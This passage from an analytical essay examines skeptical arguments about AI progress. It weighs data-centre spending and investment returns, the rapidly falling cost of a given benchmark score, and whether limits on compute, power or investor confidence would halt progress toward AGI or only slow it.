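The same article reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses generate. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position can borrow, sell shares or use up savings, but they depend more on the confidence of lenders and investors than they did when profits covered all their spending.

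At 80% growth a year, $740 billion would become about $7.8 trillion by 2030. That is about an eighth of the roughly $60 trillion the world's workers earn in a year, so growth will almost certainly slow before then unless AI is already doing a large share of their work.

Spending could also collapse if the returns disappoint. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want 10% a year, the $740 billion has to bring in about $195 billion a year after running costs, and 2027's spending will need its own return. If AI raised productivity by 0.66% over a decade, as Acemoglu estimated, the gain to a US economy of about $30 trillion would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. That would barely cover the return needed on one year's spending, even if AI companies kept the entire gain.

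The build-out looks like a terrible investment on those numbers, though the companies also sell outside the United States. But the numbers are based on AI's abilities staying roughly where they were in 2023. A return of $195 billion is about 0.3% of what the world spends on labour, so AI that could do even a few per cent of paid work might cover it. The argument from money therefore depends on how capable one already expects AI to become, and a skeptic can't use it as independent evidence that AI will fall short.

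### The falling price of a given ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

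The price of a new ability falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Other estimates of the fall are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at five- to tenfold a year. Some of the fall may come from companies selling at a loss, as a reader objected under Roodman and Bye's article. Tasks at work also involve costs that benchmarks leave out, such as checking the results.

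The same power station supports far more AI work each year, which weakens the skeptics' argument that electricity or chips will run out. This trend also weakens an argument by Toby Ord, who points out that reasoning models need extra computation every time someone uses them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues in reply that this burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls so quickly.

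The falling price of AI supports skeptics who worry about profits. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that it is hard to imagine large profits from a lead that competitors soon erase. Meanwhile, the cost of training the best language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Developers therefore have to spend more on each new model for an advantage that loses its value within months.

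A financial crash would bankrupt some owners of trained models and data centres and slow the next generation, but the models and most of the data centres would remain. Similarly, the telecommunications crash of 2001 left behind cables that other companies bought cheaply.

### Would progress stop or only slow down?

Modis's S-curves and the curves of Ge and colleagues flatten out at a ceiling, so their forecasts require something that stops progress. Resource limits don't stop it, because the existing resources remain available. Developers who run out of new text still have the old text, and existing power stations keep running during a power shortage. Growth in these inputs can fall to a low rate, but people can still find better ways to use them.

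Other weak skeptics need to show only that AI progress will slow, which would be enough for Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders need to show even less, because their forecast depends on whether factories and power stations can supply enough AI to do nearly all work by 2043.

Limits on electricity and chips give little support to strong skepticism, because power stations and factories take years to plan, which makes these limits easier to foresee than inventions. Investor sentiment is much less predictable, so a strong skeptic could reasonably say that nobody knows how long investors will keep funding AI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons current trends might break.

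*Slowdown After 2028* makes the most detailed case for a slower rate. It predicts that after 2027–2029 training computation will grow three to four times more slowly than now, and that reaching crucial abilities might then take decades. The actual time depends on how much methods improve. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in computation, this would increase effective computation about tenfold a year.

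If AGI needs a million times as much effective computation as today's models, reaching that level would take six years at the present rate. It would take nine years if growth in computation slows at the end of 2028, as the post predicts, but methods keep improving at the same pace. If methods stop improving as well, it would take about 25 years. A shortage of computing power would probably slow the search for better methods too, unless AI systems that do research get more out of each experiment.
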